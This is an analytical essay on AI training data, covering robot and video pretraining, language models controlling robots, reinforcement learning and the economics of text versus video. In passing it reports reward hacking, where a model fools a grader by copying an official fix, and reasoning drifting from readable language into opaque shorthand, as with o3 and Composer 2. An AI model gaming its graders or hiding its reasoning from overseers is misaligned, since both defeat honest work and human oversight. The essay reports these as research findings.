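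Runway skips that step and trains a model to predict the video itself. The company trained models on up to 1,000 hours of either web video or video from remotely operated robots, then fine-tuned them on robot data and measured how far from its target each one placed an object. The average error was 16.1 cm after web video and 16.0 cm after robot video, a difference well within chance. If this holds generally, scarce robot footage is no more useful for pretraining than web video.

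The experiment compared only the footage, though. Both models still needed robot data with actions afterwards, so the result doesn't show that web video can replace records of actions. An error of 16 cm is also large for most jobs. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that going from 10 to 1,000 hours of video lowered the error from about 18 cm to 16 cm, or roughly 1 cm for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 10 cm would take about a billion hours.

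Zhu Jun, who founded the Chinese video company Shengshu, combines these sources in what he calls a pyramid. He told China's Science and Technology Daily that internet video is the broad base, from which a model learns that cups don't float upwards. Real robot recordings are the tip, and from them it learns whether a particular grip will slip. He warns that if a simple model is trained on everything at once, the internet video can outweigh the robot recordings.

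Touch may matter less than this suggests. The interviewee in *Scientific American* had expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. On a visit to the robotics company Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots had done both using only cameras, after enough demonstrations. These two tasks weaken the argument that robots must supply data that cameras can't, though they don't show that force data is useless.

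#### Deployed fleets

Goldberg's remedy is to put robots to work before they are general-purpose. A company combines a learned model with conventional engineering to make a robot reliable enough to earn money at one job, then trains the model on the data the robot collects. As the robots improve, the company can deploy more of them and collect more data. Ambi used recordings from sorting packages to help its machines learn to stack them, and Waymo's robot taxis collect driving data in the same way. Goldberg has a stake in Ambi's success, but the 200,000 hours of data show that the method can produce a lot of data.

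It is less certain whether that data is broad enough. Cars record an enormous variety of streets and weather, but their recordings show steering and braking, not grasping objects. What a model can learn from a fleet's data depends largely on the range of jobs the fleet does, whereas the fleet's size affects how fast the data arrives.

### Starting from a vision-language model

Because robot recordings are scarce, developers nearly always start with a model already trained on other data. The established choice is a vision-language model, which is trained on text and on images with text. Developers then adapt it to output movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

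The developer collects demonstrations in which each camera picture comes with a written instruction and the motor command that the operator gave at that moment. The commands must then be converted into tokens that a language model can produce. RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave each step a token. If a gripper can move up to 5 cm left or right between two pictures, each step covers 0.39 mm, and a move of 2 cm to the right is step 179. The model learns to predict this token as it would predict a word. On the robot, a program converts the token back into a movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

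Later models such as Physical Intelligence's π0 produce smooth movements directly, using flow matching, the noise-removing method that the joint-training experiments used for images. They still start from a vision-language model. This lets a robot find a purple comb, for example, even if none of its demonstrations included one, because the model learned the words and the appearance from other data.

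Google's robot models rely heavily on language. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* describes the first of them as Gemini 2.0 with physical action added as a new kind of output. By September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had divided the work between two models. One plans the task, can search the web for information such as local recycling rules, and sends each step in ordinary language to the other, which turns it into movement.

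### Starting from a video model

The alternative is to start with a model that has learned to generate video. Developers call the result a world action model. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take a video generator that can already turn noise into plausible footage.
2. Give it the current camera picture and a written instruction, with noise in place of both the coming frames and the coming motor commands.
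3. Train it on robot recordings to remove the noise from both together, so that the commands fit the footage it predicts.
4. On the robot, carry out the first few commands, take a new picture and start again.

A world action model starts from video, which teaches it how scenes change, while a VLA starts mostly with knowledge of what things are and what people say about them. V-JEPA 2 also starts from video, but it searches for actions by predicting their results, whereas a world action model outputs actions directly.

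In this design, the user still gives the instruction in words, but the robot model is no longer built mainly from text. This makes world action models the nearest commercial example of the change Li and LeCun expect.

### Published results for the two designs

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action (VLA) model on 10 November. Its most quoted result is a 96 percent success rate in two working Mercedes-Benz factories, one in Hungary and one in Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them in containers in the order the production line needed. Google hasn't published the number of trials or how quickly the robot worked, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

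For comparison, Ambi's machines drop a package "a few times an hour" while handling about 500, a success rate above 99 percent. The brackets are probably harder to handle, but a factory would still have to clear up one failure in every 25 attempts.

The model's laboratory results show more of its range. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its success rate compared with the previous model's rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent for taking a mug off a hook, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

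Runway released Praxis-1, a world action model with 27 billion parameters, the day after Google's announcement. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a success rate of 46.2 percent over 1,200 episodes on Nvidia's RoboLab-120 benchmark. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a VLA, scored 28.0 percent. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in a warehouse test, Praxis-1 learned to clear a pile of planks from thirty minutes of examples and succeeded in six of ten tries. With only ten tries, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

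The 18-point lead over π0.5 is too large to be chance, but it isn't good evidence that video is the better starting point. Praxis-1 has roughly nine times as many parameters, and π0.5 dates from April 2025. Physical Intelligence has released newer models since. Runway claims only that Praxis-1 beats every *open-weight* VLA on the leaderboard, so closed models may rank higher. Its comparison doesn't include Gemini Robotics 2.5 or GR00T 2, which Nvidia had released two days earlier.

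A fair test would train a language-based model and a video-based model of the same size on the same robot recordings, then compare them on the same tasks. The closest comparison comes from Nvidia researchers, who reported in early 2026 that their video-based world action model, DreamZero, did more than twice as well as leading VLAs in real-robot tests on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places. But DreamZero was also several times larger than a typical VLA, so size may account for part of its lead.

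### General language models as robot controllers

While robotics companies were comparing these designs, general frontier models began to control robots without first being turned into robot models. They act as coding agents. The model looks at camera images, writes and runs a program that moves the robot, then looks again.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

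The average combines very different results on different tasks. Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks accounted for 30 of its 61 successes. In the same test, all the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. A piano key stays in place and only needs pressing in the right spot, while a shirt changes shape as soon as the robot touches it. People expect video or touch data to teach this sort of physical behaviour.

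At least one model has had some success with cloth, though. The company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts, and tied a knot.

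Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, on which these two general models now rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. A 400-point lead on the index means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. The leading model's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

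General models are still slow and expensive controllers. On the hardest real-robot tasks in the index, the best model completes about one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay by an MIT researcher, adds that doubts about reliability and the delay between commands matter most where a mistake is dangerous.

How well a language model controls a robot also depends heavily on how the two are connected. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for that robot. This suggests that some of what looks like a language model's physical skill comes from the controller.

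*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared two ways of connecting GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot. When the model chose from a list of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25 percent of attempts on a simple test. When it worked from camera images and directed the movements itself, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts on a harder test, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. This suggests that Astra, though called a language model, needs camera images to control a robot well.

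### Does robot data reach general frontier models?

So far, frontier models have contributed more to robotics than robotics data has contributed to frontier models. Google built a robot model from Gemini, then used that model's demonstrations to improve the robot model. Companies like Ambi and Waymo have little reason to give their recordings to a frontier developer, and those recordings would be a small part of a pretraining run anyway.

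The recent jump in robot control may mean this is changing. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those with better coding scores were usually better with robots, as expected, since the agents work by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which corresponds to about nine times the odds. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the trend, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is close to it. Measures of general intelligence don't explain the difference either. Playground believes the leading developers have started fine-tuning their general models for robots.

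The rival explanation is that robot control is a by-product of other skills. According to *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (未尽研究, 2026), Anthropic's team regards robotics as an overflow of general ability that needs no special training. The history of GPT-6 Astra gives this some support. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how OpenAI first showed off 3D models that Astra had made of a house and a car transmission. People wondered whether the same spatial skill would work on robots, and an OpenAI employee soon had Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. A model that has practised 3D design on a computer might well do better at robotics than a forecast based on coding alone would suggest.

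Playground acknowledges that public results can't yet identify the cause. If developers fine-tuned their models on robot recordings, frontier training already includes physical interaction data, though probably very little. If they didn't, models trained mostly on text, code and images overtook dedicated robot models without such data, and the case for collecting millions of hours of it is weaker than it was a year ago.

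Opinion in the field is also divided. 未尽研究 reports that most participants at a large robotics conference in autumn 2026 expected general and specialised models to share the work. Robot data would then stay mainly in the specialised models, and a general model would give them instructions, as in Google's factory trial. But OpenAI, which closed its robotics team some years ago, is building a humanoid again. A company that owns both the robots and the frontier model can train the model on the robots' recordings without needing anyone else's permission.

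General models that control robots also produce interaction data with every attempt at a task, and their developers could train on it. The amounts would be small at current prices. Completing a million tasks of the hardest kind would cost $115 million in tokens and yield about 500,000 hours of recordings. At 30 tokens per second of recording, that is 54 billion tokens, less than half a percent of K2-Horizon's text training data.

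## Does learning by trial and error move training away from human text?

A language model working in software can produce interaction data much faster than a robot can, because a program's tests return a result in seconds and thousands of copies of the model can work at once. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is the best-known argument that such data will overtake human text. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, where he helped create AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They predict that agents will learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and observations, and that this experience will eventually dwarf the human data used today.

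### Silver and Sutton's argument

The argument has roughly six steps:

1. Imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but it probably can't make the system better than people at most of them, because new theorems and inventions aren't in the data yet.
2. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model.
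3. Further progress therefore needs a source of data that improves as the model does. A fixed recipe for synthetic data would soon fall behind.
4. A system's own attempts are such a source, since a stronger system can try harder things.
5. The score for each attempt has to come from its consequences. If people judge an action before anyone knows how it turns out, the system can't discover strategies that people underrate.
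6. Agents can now act in software, and reinforcement learning works on open-ended problems, so the change can begin.

Later evidence has weakened the second step most. Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", and OpenAI's pretraining loss at the time was consistent with that. The loss has fallen much faster in 2026, so the earlier slowdown is no longer evidence that human text is running short.

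Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more, so human proofs made up about 0.1 percent of the total. But people contributed more than those proofs, because they also wrote many of the problems AlphaProof practised on, which a language model then translated into formal notation.

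The fifth step is the hardest to carry out beyond mathematics and code. Silver and Sutton suggest scoring a fitness assistant by its user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and using the user's satisfaction to decide how much each measure counts. Such a score takes months to collect and still depends partly on what a person reports. They acknowledge both problems and note that progress could be slower because physical actions take time.

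### How a model learns from fixing a bug

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training environments. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the result.

Suppose a hotel's booking program charges for the wrong number of nights when a stay includes 29 February. The environment is a copy of the program with a command line and a file editor. The instruction is a customer's complaint. The grader runs one test that currently fails and 40 that currently pass, and gives a reward of 1 if all 41 pass afterwards and 0 otherwise. Training then goes like this:

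1. The model writes a command, such as a search for the code that counts nights. The environment returns the output, and the model writes its next command.
2. When the model declares the job finished, the grader runs the tests.
3. The developer repeats the task from the beginning, say eight times. Two attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.25.
4. The training algorithm subtracts that average from each reward, which leaves 0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. It adjusts the parameters to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

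Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a form of learning by trial and error in which the model never trains on the same task twice. Cursor adds smaller rewards for coding style and clear communication, and a penalty for effort that is strongest on easy tasks.

Graders are easy to fool. In the booking example, the model might find the official fix in a later version of the program and copy it. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the most important quality of an environment was resistance to this kind of cheating.

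If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. An untrained model would almost never do that. With K2-Horizon's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, it would write a particular ten-token line about once in 10⁵⁴ tries. AlphaZero could start untrained because a board game offers few legal moves and always produces a result. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* concludes that the same approach isn't yet practical for reasoning in language, so developers start from a pretrained model.

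### Compute and spending

The leading developers don't publish a breakdown of their training compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that AI labs were "laser focused" on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning. The highest reported figure comes from a chart by Cursor, described in BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. The chart attributes 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute to Cursor's own training and 15 percent to the open Kimi models it was built on. Cursor's share includes further pretraining on code as well as reinforcement learning, so the chart doesn't show how much went to reinforcement learning alone.

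Calculations of the best way to split training compute give reinforcement learning a smaller share than pretraining. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining gets the most compute, and reinforcement learning's share rises and then falls as the compute budget grows. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a formula fitted to chess models puts the best share for reinforcement learning at about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 percent for one with 680 million. Neither result is strong evidence about the best split for a model thousands of times larger.

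The compute required is also a reason to expect the share to stop growing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to show that letting a reasoning model reason 100 times longer gave about the same gain as training it with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Early increases were practical because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by 100 only doubles total training compute. Multiplying it by 100 again makes the total about 50 times larger.

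All these shares refer to final training runs. Epoch AI found that such runs were a small part of spending on research compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax.

The share of compute may also overstate how much a model learns by trial and error. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. New code contains 1.3 bits per token that GPT-4 couldn't predict, so 6,500 tokens would contain about 8,500 such bits. That gap is very large, even though much of the information in the code is trivia such as variable names and the one bit concerns something the developer cares about.

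Companies now sell training environments. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website, and around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Spent entirely on tasks, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers use about $2,400 of compute per task, so training on them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion.

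People still write many of these tasks, but the amount of text is small. Five million tasks of 5,000 tokens each would come to 25 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the pretraining text for K2-Horizon's largest model. Developers are also automating some of this work. Cursor, for example, uses earlier versions of its model to set up environments for later ones.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

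If reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities, human text matters less as training goes on, but if it mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, pretraining still determines what the model can do.

Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems by giving it many tries at each one. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success in 256 tries. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised scores on a single try, but the original models scored higher than the trained ones when both had hundreds of tries. The trained models solved almost nothing that the originals couldn't.

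Later experiments on small models mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. Longer training can modestly improve reasoning itself, according to the paper.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the words that account for a model's improvement after reinforcement learning. The original 4-billion-parameter model solved 10.0 percent of 120 competition problems on a single try, and the trained version solved 19.3 percent. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This happened at about 4 percent of positions and raised the score to 18.4 percent. Making the original model begin with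 "Alright", with no other change, raised its score to 13.2 percent.

An opening word can't teach a model mathematics. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) traces the effect of such openings to associations in the pretraining data, and shows that changing those data can give an arbitrary token the same effect. The 4 percent result is less clear, because it comes to about 250 tokens in an average answer. Some of those tokens may contain the key step, and each one affects everything written after it.

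Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the versions they started from, all of which had already learned to reason at length. Most of the change came from whether the model finished within the token limit in cases where the original often ran out of tokens before answering. When the original had enough tokens, the trained model was right more often on problems both could finish. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set of questions. Yang allowed only eight tries per problem, which should make new abilities look more common than they are.

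The evidence on the other side comes from longer training or different tasks. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. Yang tested ProRL v2, a later model from the same line of work, and found that its whole gain on physics problems came from finishing in time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that reinforcement learning on hard chess puzzles raised some correct moves from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but also made some wrong moves more likely. A model already produces a move with 4 percent probability about once in 25 tries, so ranking that move higher need not reflect a new ability.

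Cursor's result deserves more weight because Composer 2 is a product model with about a trillion parameters. Its average score and its best score over several tries both rose during training, which rules out the narrowing Yue's group saw, at least for the number of tries Cursor used. The result doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. If the chance of success on a task rises from 1 to 5 percent, the chance of at least one success in 16 tries rises from 15 to 56 percent, even though the model could already do the task occasionally.

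On long tasks, the distinction between making a model more reliable and giving it a new ability loses much of its meaning. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and the model has to get each one right. At 90 percent reliability per step, it completes the job about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent, it succeeds 37 percent of the time. The model could already do every step, but for anyone who needs the whole job done, the improvement amounts to a new ability.

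The studies of small models are therefore good evidence that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly improve reliability, but they are a poor guide to what long training does in a frontier model. OpenAI's models have produced important mathematical results that no human text contained, but outsiders can't tell how much of that came from trial and error and how much from better pretraining.

### Does the reasoning stay in ordinary language?

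Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The grader in the booking example checks only the program, so an attempt with unreadable reasoning earns the same reward as one with clear reasoning. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought. They expect systems that learn from experience to find better ones, and warn that this may make the systems harder to interpret.

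Many developers, including Cursor, add a penalty to training that slows such a drift. The penalty grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. If the reference model gives a token a 1 percent chance and the new model gives it 50 percent, choosing that token adds ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, to the penalty before weighting. An invented shorthand would incur a large penalty because the reference model would give nearly every token of it a low probability.

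The small models that researchers have examined pick up new habits but still write ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues studied a trained model that began nearly every answer the same way and used "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the original model. In Yang's experiment on a model that already reasoned at length, training halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually". Reinforcement learning seems to favour whichever habits earn the most reward within the length limit.

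Larger models trained by reinforcement learning have produced stranger text. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the next version for keeping to one language, and its performance fell slightly. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research published reasoning by o3 that used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in ways that were hard to understand. Cursor saw Composer 2 begin to leave long passages of reasoning in its code comments, and added rewards to discourage unwanted habits.

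Composer 2 also summarizes its own work so that it can continue when a task is too long to fit in its memory. Summaries that lead to success earn the same reward as the rest of the attempt, and they only have to be useful to the model. These summaries seem a likely place for a private shorthand to develop, though Cursor doesn't report one.

These examples show models' wording drifting away from normal usage, and DeepSeek's result suggests that making text more readable can slightly reduce performance. They don't show models replacing human language with a new one, and they don't show whether the concepts behind the words change.

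### What happens to human text's share

Trial and error could reduce human text to a small share of training without any increase in video. For example, a developer could pretrain only on text, half of it written by other models, and then run reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

| Reinforcement learning's share of compute | Human-written text | Text from models and software | Video and sensor data |
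|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 85% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 0% |

Silver and Sutton could be right about human data in the last row, while anyone expecting training to move to video would be wrong.

Such a model would still depend on its pretraining. In the chess experiments, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a language model trained on mathematics and in Cursor's tests of a coding model at three levels of pretraining. Although Cursor has put so much compute into later training, it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

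Reinforcement learning brings in some images. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expenses. In some of these tasks the model works from screenshots, while in others it reads a structured text version of the page or sends commands directly to the software. Screenshots could therefore become a larger part of training, but they show menus and spreadsheets, so a model would learn little from them about how objects move.

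In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver illustrated the era of experience with a video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down. The coding agents of 2026 also learn from the consequences of their actions, but they receive them as test results and error messages. Silver and Sutton also give examples of agents that read wearable sensors, operate telescopes and control laboratory robots. If developers trained agents on such tasks, sensor data would grow along with trial and error, but each attempt takes hours or months, while a coding agent can be scored within seconds of finishing.

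## Why might language stay at the centre of frontier training?

Coding agents that learn by trial and error still read and write text, even when no person wrote it. Language could therefore stay at the centre of training even after human writing becomes a small part of the training data. The arguments for this support two predictions. The stronger is that language will still make up most of the data. The weaker is that models will train on language first, as a foundation, and may later train on far more video than text.

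### Text is dense

People write down only a small part of what they see, usually the part that matters to them. A camera at a road junction records every second of the year, while the police report on the one serious accident fills two pages. If a model learns more from a text token than from a video token, and both take the same compute, a developer with a fixed budget should choose text.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They divide the information in a dataset into structure that a model can learn, which they call epiplexity, and noise that no model could predict with the compute available, such as the exact value of each pixel in a photograph. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

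Suppose the loss on one dataset falls in a straight line from 4 to 2 over a billion tokens, while on another it makes the same straight-line fall over the first 100 million tokens and then stays flat. Both models end with the same loss, but the area between the loss curve and the final loss is ten times as large for the first model, so by this measure it learned ten times as much.

In one study, researchers trained models of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most learnable structure and images the least. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99 percent of it was noise. The researchers then used published scaling laws to estimate the structure in a trillion tokens each of language, images and video. Language again had the most, and video had less than images of the same resolution, probably because neighbouring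 frames repeat each other.

These results depend on how a model encodes images. The estimated structure rose considerably when the researchers used figures for images converted into codes from a fixed list, probably because the codes leave out fine detail. Video's low score may partly reflect the training method, since LeCun's JEPA models don't have to predict most of the noise.

Text also teaches less as a model reads more of it. If loss falls as a power of the amount of data D, with exponent β, the area formula implies that

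structure learned from the next token ∝ D^(−β)

If β is 0.3, going from 1 trillion to 100 trillion text tokens cuts the value of the next token to about a quarter (100^(−0.3) = 0.25). A model would then learn more per token from a new source than from more text, even if the new source started out only a third as dense as text did. But epiplexity doesn't measure whether structure is useful, so the model might not learn anything useful from the new source.

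Density is a real argument for language making up most of the data, but it gets weaker as developers use up the good text.

### Some subjects exist mainly in language

A camera can't directly record contract law, mathematics, software or much of science. Video lectures on these subjects exist, but most of what they teach is in the words. At 150 words a minute, an hour's lecture comes to about 12,000 text tokens. At 30 tokens a second, the pictures add another 108,000, mostly showing someone standing at a board.

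Mathematical results from 2026 show how far a model can get with symbols. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions OpenAI's computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman describes a physicist who gave OpenAI's model a problem he had been working on for some time and got a solution 12 hours later. Brockman considers the debate over how far text models can go "definitively answered" and expects them to lead to artificial general intelligence.

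The proofs are strong evidence that a model can do original work in abstract subjects without experience of the physical world. They are weaker evidence for the importance of human text in particular, since frontier models also train on images and on their own attempts at problems, which are checked for correctness. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because a computer can verify every step.

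Researchers disagree about whether the same approach will work for everything else. LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, argue that language models alone won't be enough, according to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*. Zhu Jun of Shengshu told China's Science and Technology Daily that neither language models nor world models can reach general intelligence alone. He compares language models to the parts of the brain that handle language, and world models to the parts that anticipate movement.

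A more basic problem is that the argument supports a minimum amount of text, not a minimum share. If a developer added 150 trillion video tokens to K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion text tokens, the model would still train on every proof and program, but text would make up 9 percent of the total. In small joint-training experiments, adding raw video did little harm to a model's text skills. Abstract subjects are therefore a good reason to keep text, but they are a reason for text to dominate only if developers also put most of their compute into those subjects.

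### Language training prepares a model to see

Text can also help with vision, as the joint-training experiments found. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, looked into which kinds of text help. The researchers, at Meta and the University of Oxford, ran more than 100 controlled experiments with models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on text alone and then gave it vision in the same way:

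1. They connected an image encoder to the language model through a small network, and trained only that network on 1 million captioned images.
2. They trained the system on about 3.5 million instructions with answers, of which about 2 million included images.
3. They tested it on 16 sets of questions about images.

Only the pretraining varied, so differences in the visual scores had to come from the text or the model's size. In the main experiments, models with 3 billion parameters were each trained on 30 billion tokens. Visual scores rose with the share of reasoning text (code, mathematics and science) until it reached about three-quarters of the total. Descriptions of how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. The best mixture had about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual description.

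The exact recipe shouldn't be taken too seriously, because average scores in that search ranged only from 30.7 to 32.7, the second-best mixture scored 0.1 points below the best, and the researchers used one random seed throughout.

The general benefit of reasoning text is better supported. It appeared with three image encoders, two of which had learned from images without captions. This answers a worry about many joint-training experiments, whose encoders had already learned from language. Perception depended more on the choice of encoder and on later visual training. When the researchers removed instructions that exercised perception, scores fell most on reading text and charts and on answering general questions about pictures.

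The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers, and had another language model judge the explanations. Raising the share of code-reasoning text from zero to 100 percent made the explanations more than six times as long, but the proportion judged logically sound rose only from 4.5 to 9.5 percent. The models had therefore learned to imitate the style of careful reasoning better than they had learned to reason soundly.

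Finally, the researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Reasoning text made up about 33 percent of one model's training data and 52 percent of the other's.

| Questions about images | 33% reasoning text | 52% reasoning text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.9 | 49.6 | 2.7 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.5 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Science and mathematics | 28.4 | 29.0 | 0.7 |
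| Space, counting and visual puzzles | 46.3 | 46.6 | 0.3 |

The second model did better on all four, but it improved less on the last two rows, which Han and colleagues class as mostly reasoning, than on the first two, which they class as mostly perception. This is odd because, on their account, the extra reasoning text should help most with reasoning.

The study can't rule out the possibility that text gives only a head start, which would disappear if the model then saw billions of images instead of a few million. It also covers only still images. Starting with text may have a drawback too, since models that get their visual data late can rely too much on language. These results support only the prediction that language comes first, since a developer could accept all of them, begin with text, and then train on ten times as much video.

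### Customers pay for text and code

Developers have limited compute, and much of the paid demand is for writing, programming and research, so they may drop video products, as OpenAI decided to do with its video generator Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported on 24 March that OpenAI would shut down the app, the website and access for outside programmers. Sora was using a lot of compute, and OpenAI was prioritising chips, capital and business products. The week before, its head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told staff to pause "side quests" and focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

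According to Tangermann's *Slopped Out*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI closed Sora to free compute for coding and business products built on its coming model, Spud. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, telling CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*). CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* adds that the app was losing popularity, which must have made the choice easier. The Journal's report is therefore broadly right about the product, but the research continues, and the Sora team now works on simulating the world for robots.

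Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI lacked the compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and a system that solves hard problems. He described Sora as a different branch of technology from the GPT models and said pursuing both was very hard. OpenAI kept image generation because it runs on the GPT architecture. The company was choosing one kind of model, which it could still train on more pictures, sound or video. Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by making this bet, Brockman answered, "absolutely, yes".

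Investors have made a similar choice, though the size of the imbalance depends on whose figures are used. The Science and Technology Daily article cites the research firm CB Insights for worldwide funding of physical AI (AI for robots and other machines that act in the world). The funding figure for OpenAI and Anthropic comes from Crunchbase, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026).

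| Funding in 2026 | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | January to June | $217 billion |
| Physical AI worldwide, according to CB Insights | January to July | $7.38 billion |
| Embodied AI (mainly robots) in China | January to June | $13.8 billion |
| Physical AI in North America, including acquisitions | January to March | $24.2 billion |

Going by the first two rows, two language-model companies raised 29 times as much as all of physical AI. Most of that money came in two rounds, $120 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic (James, 2026, *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*).

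But CB Insights must be using a narrow definition. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) gives a larger sum for China alone, and ION Analytics gives one more than three times as large for a single quarter in North America. Waymo's robot taxis account for $16 billion of the North American figure. The last two rows together come to $38 billion, which is still less than a fifth of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised. (All of these are sums raised. How much of the money goes into training, and on what data, is unknown.)

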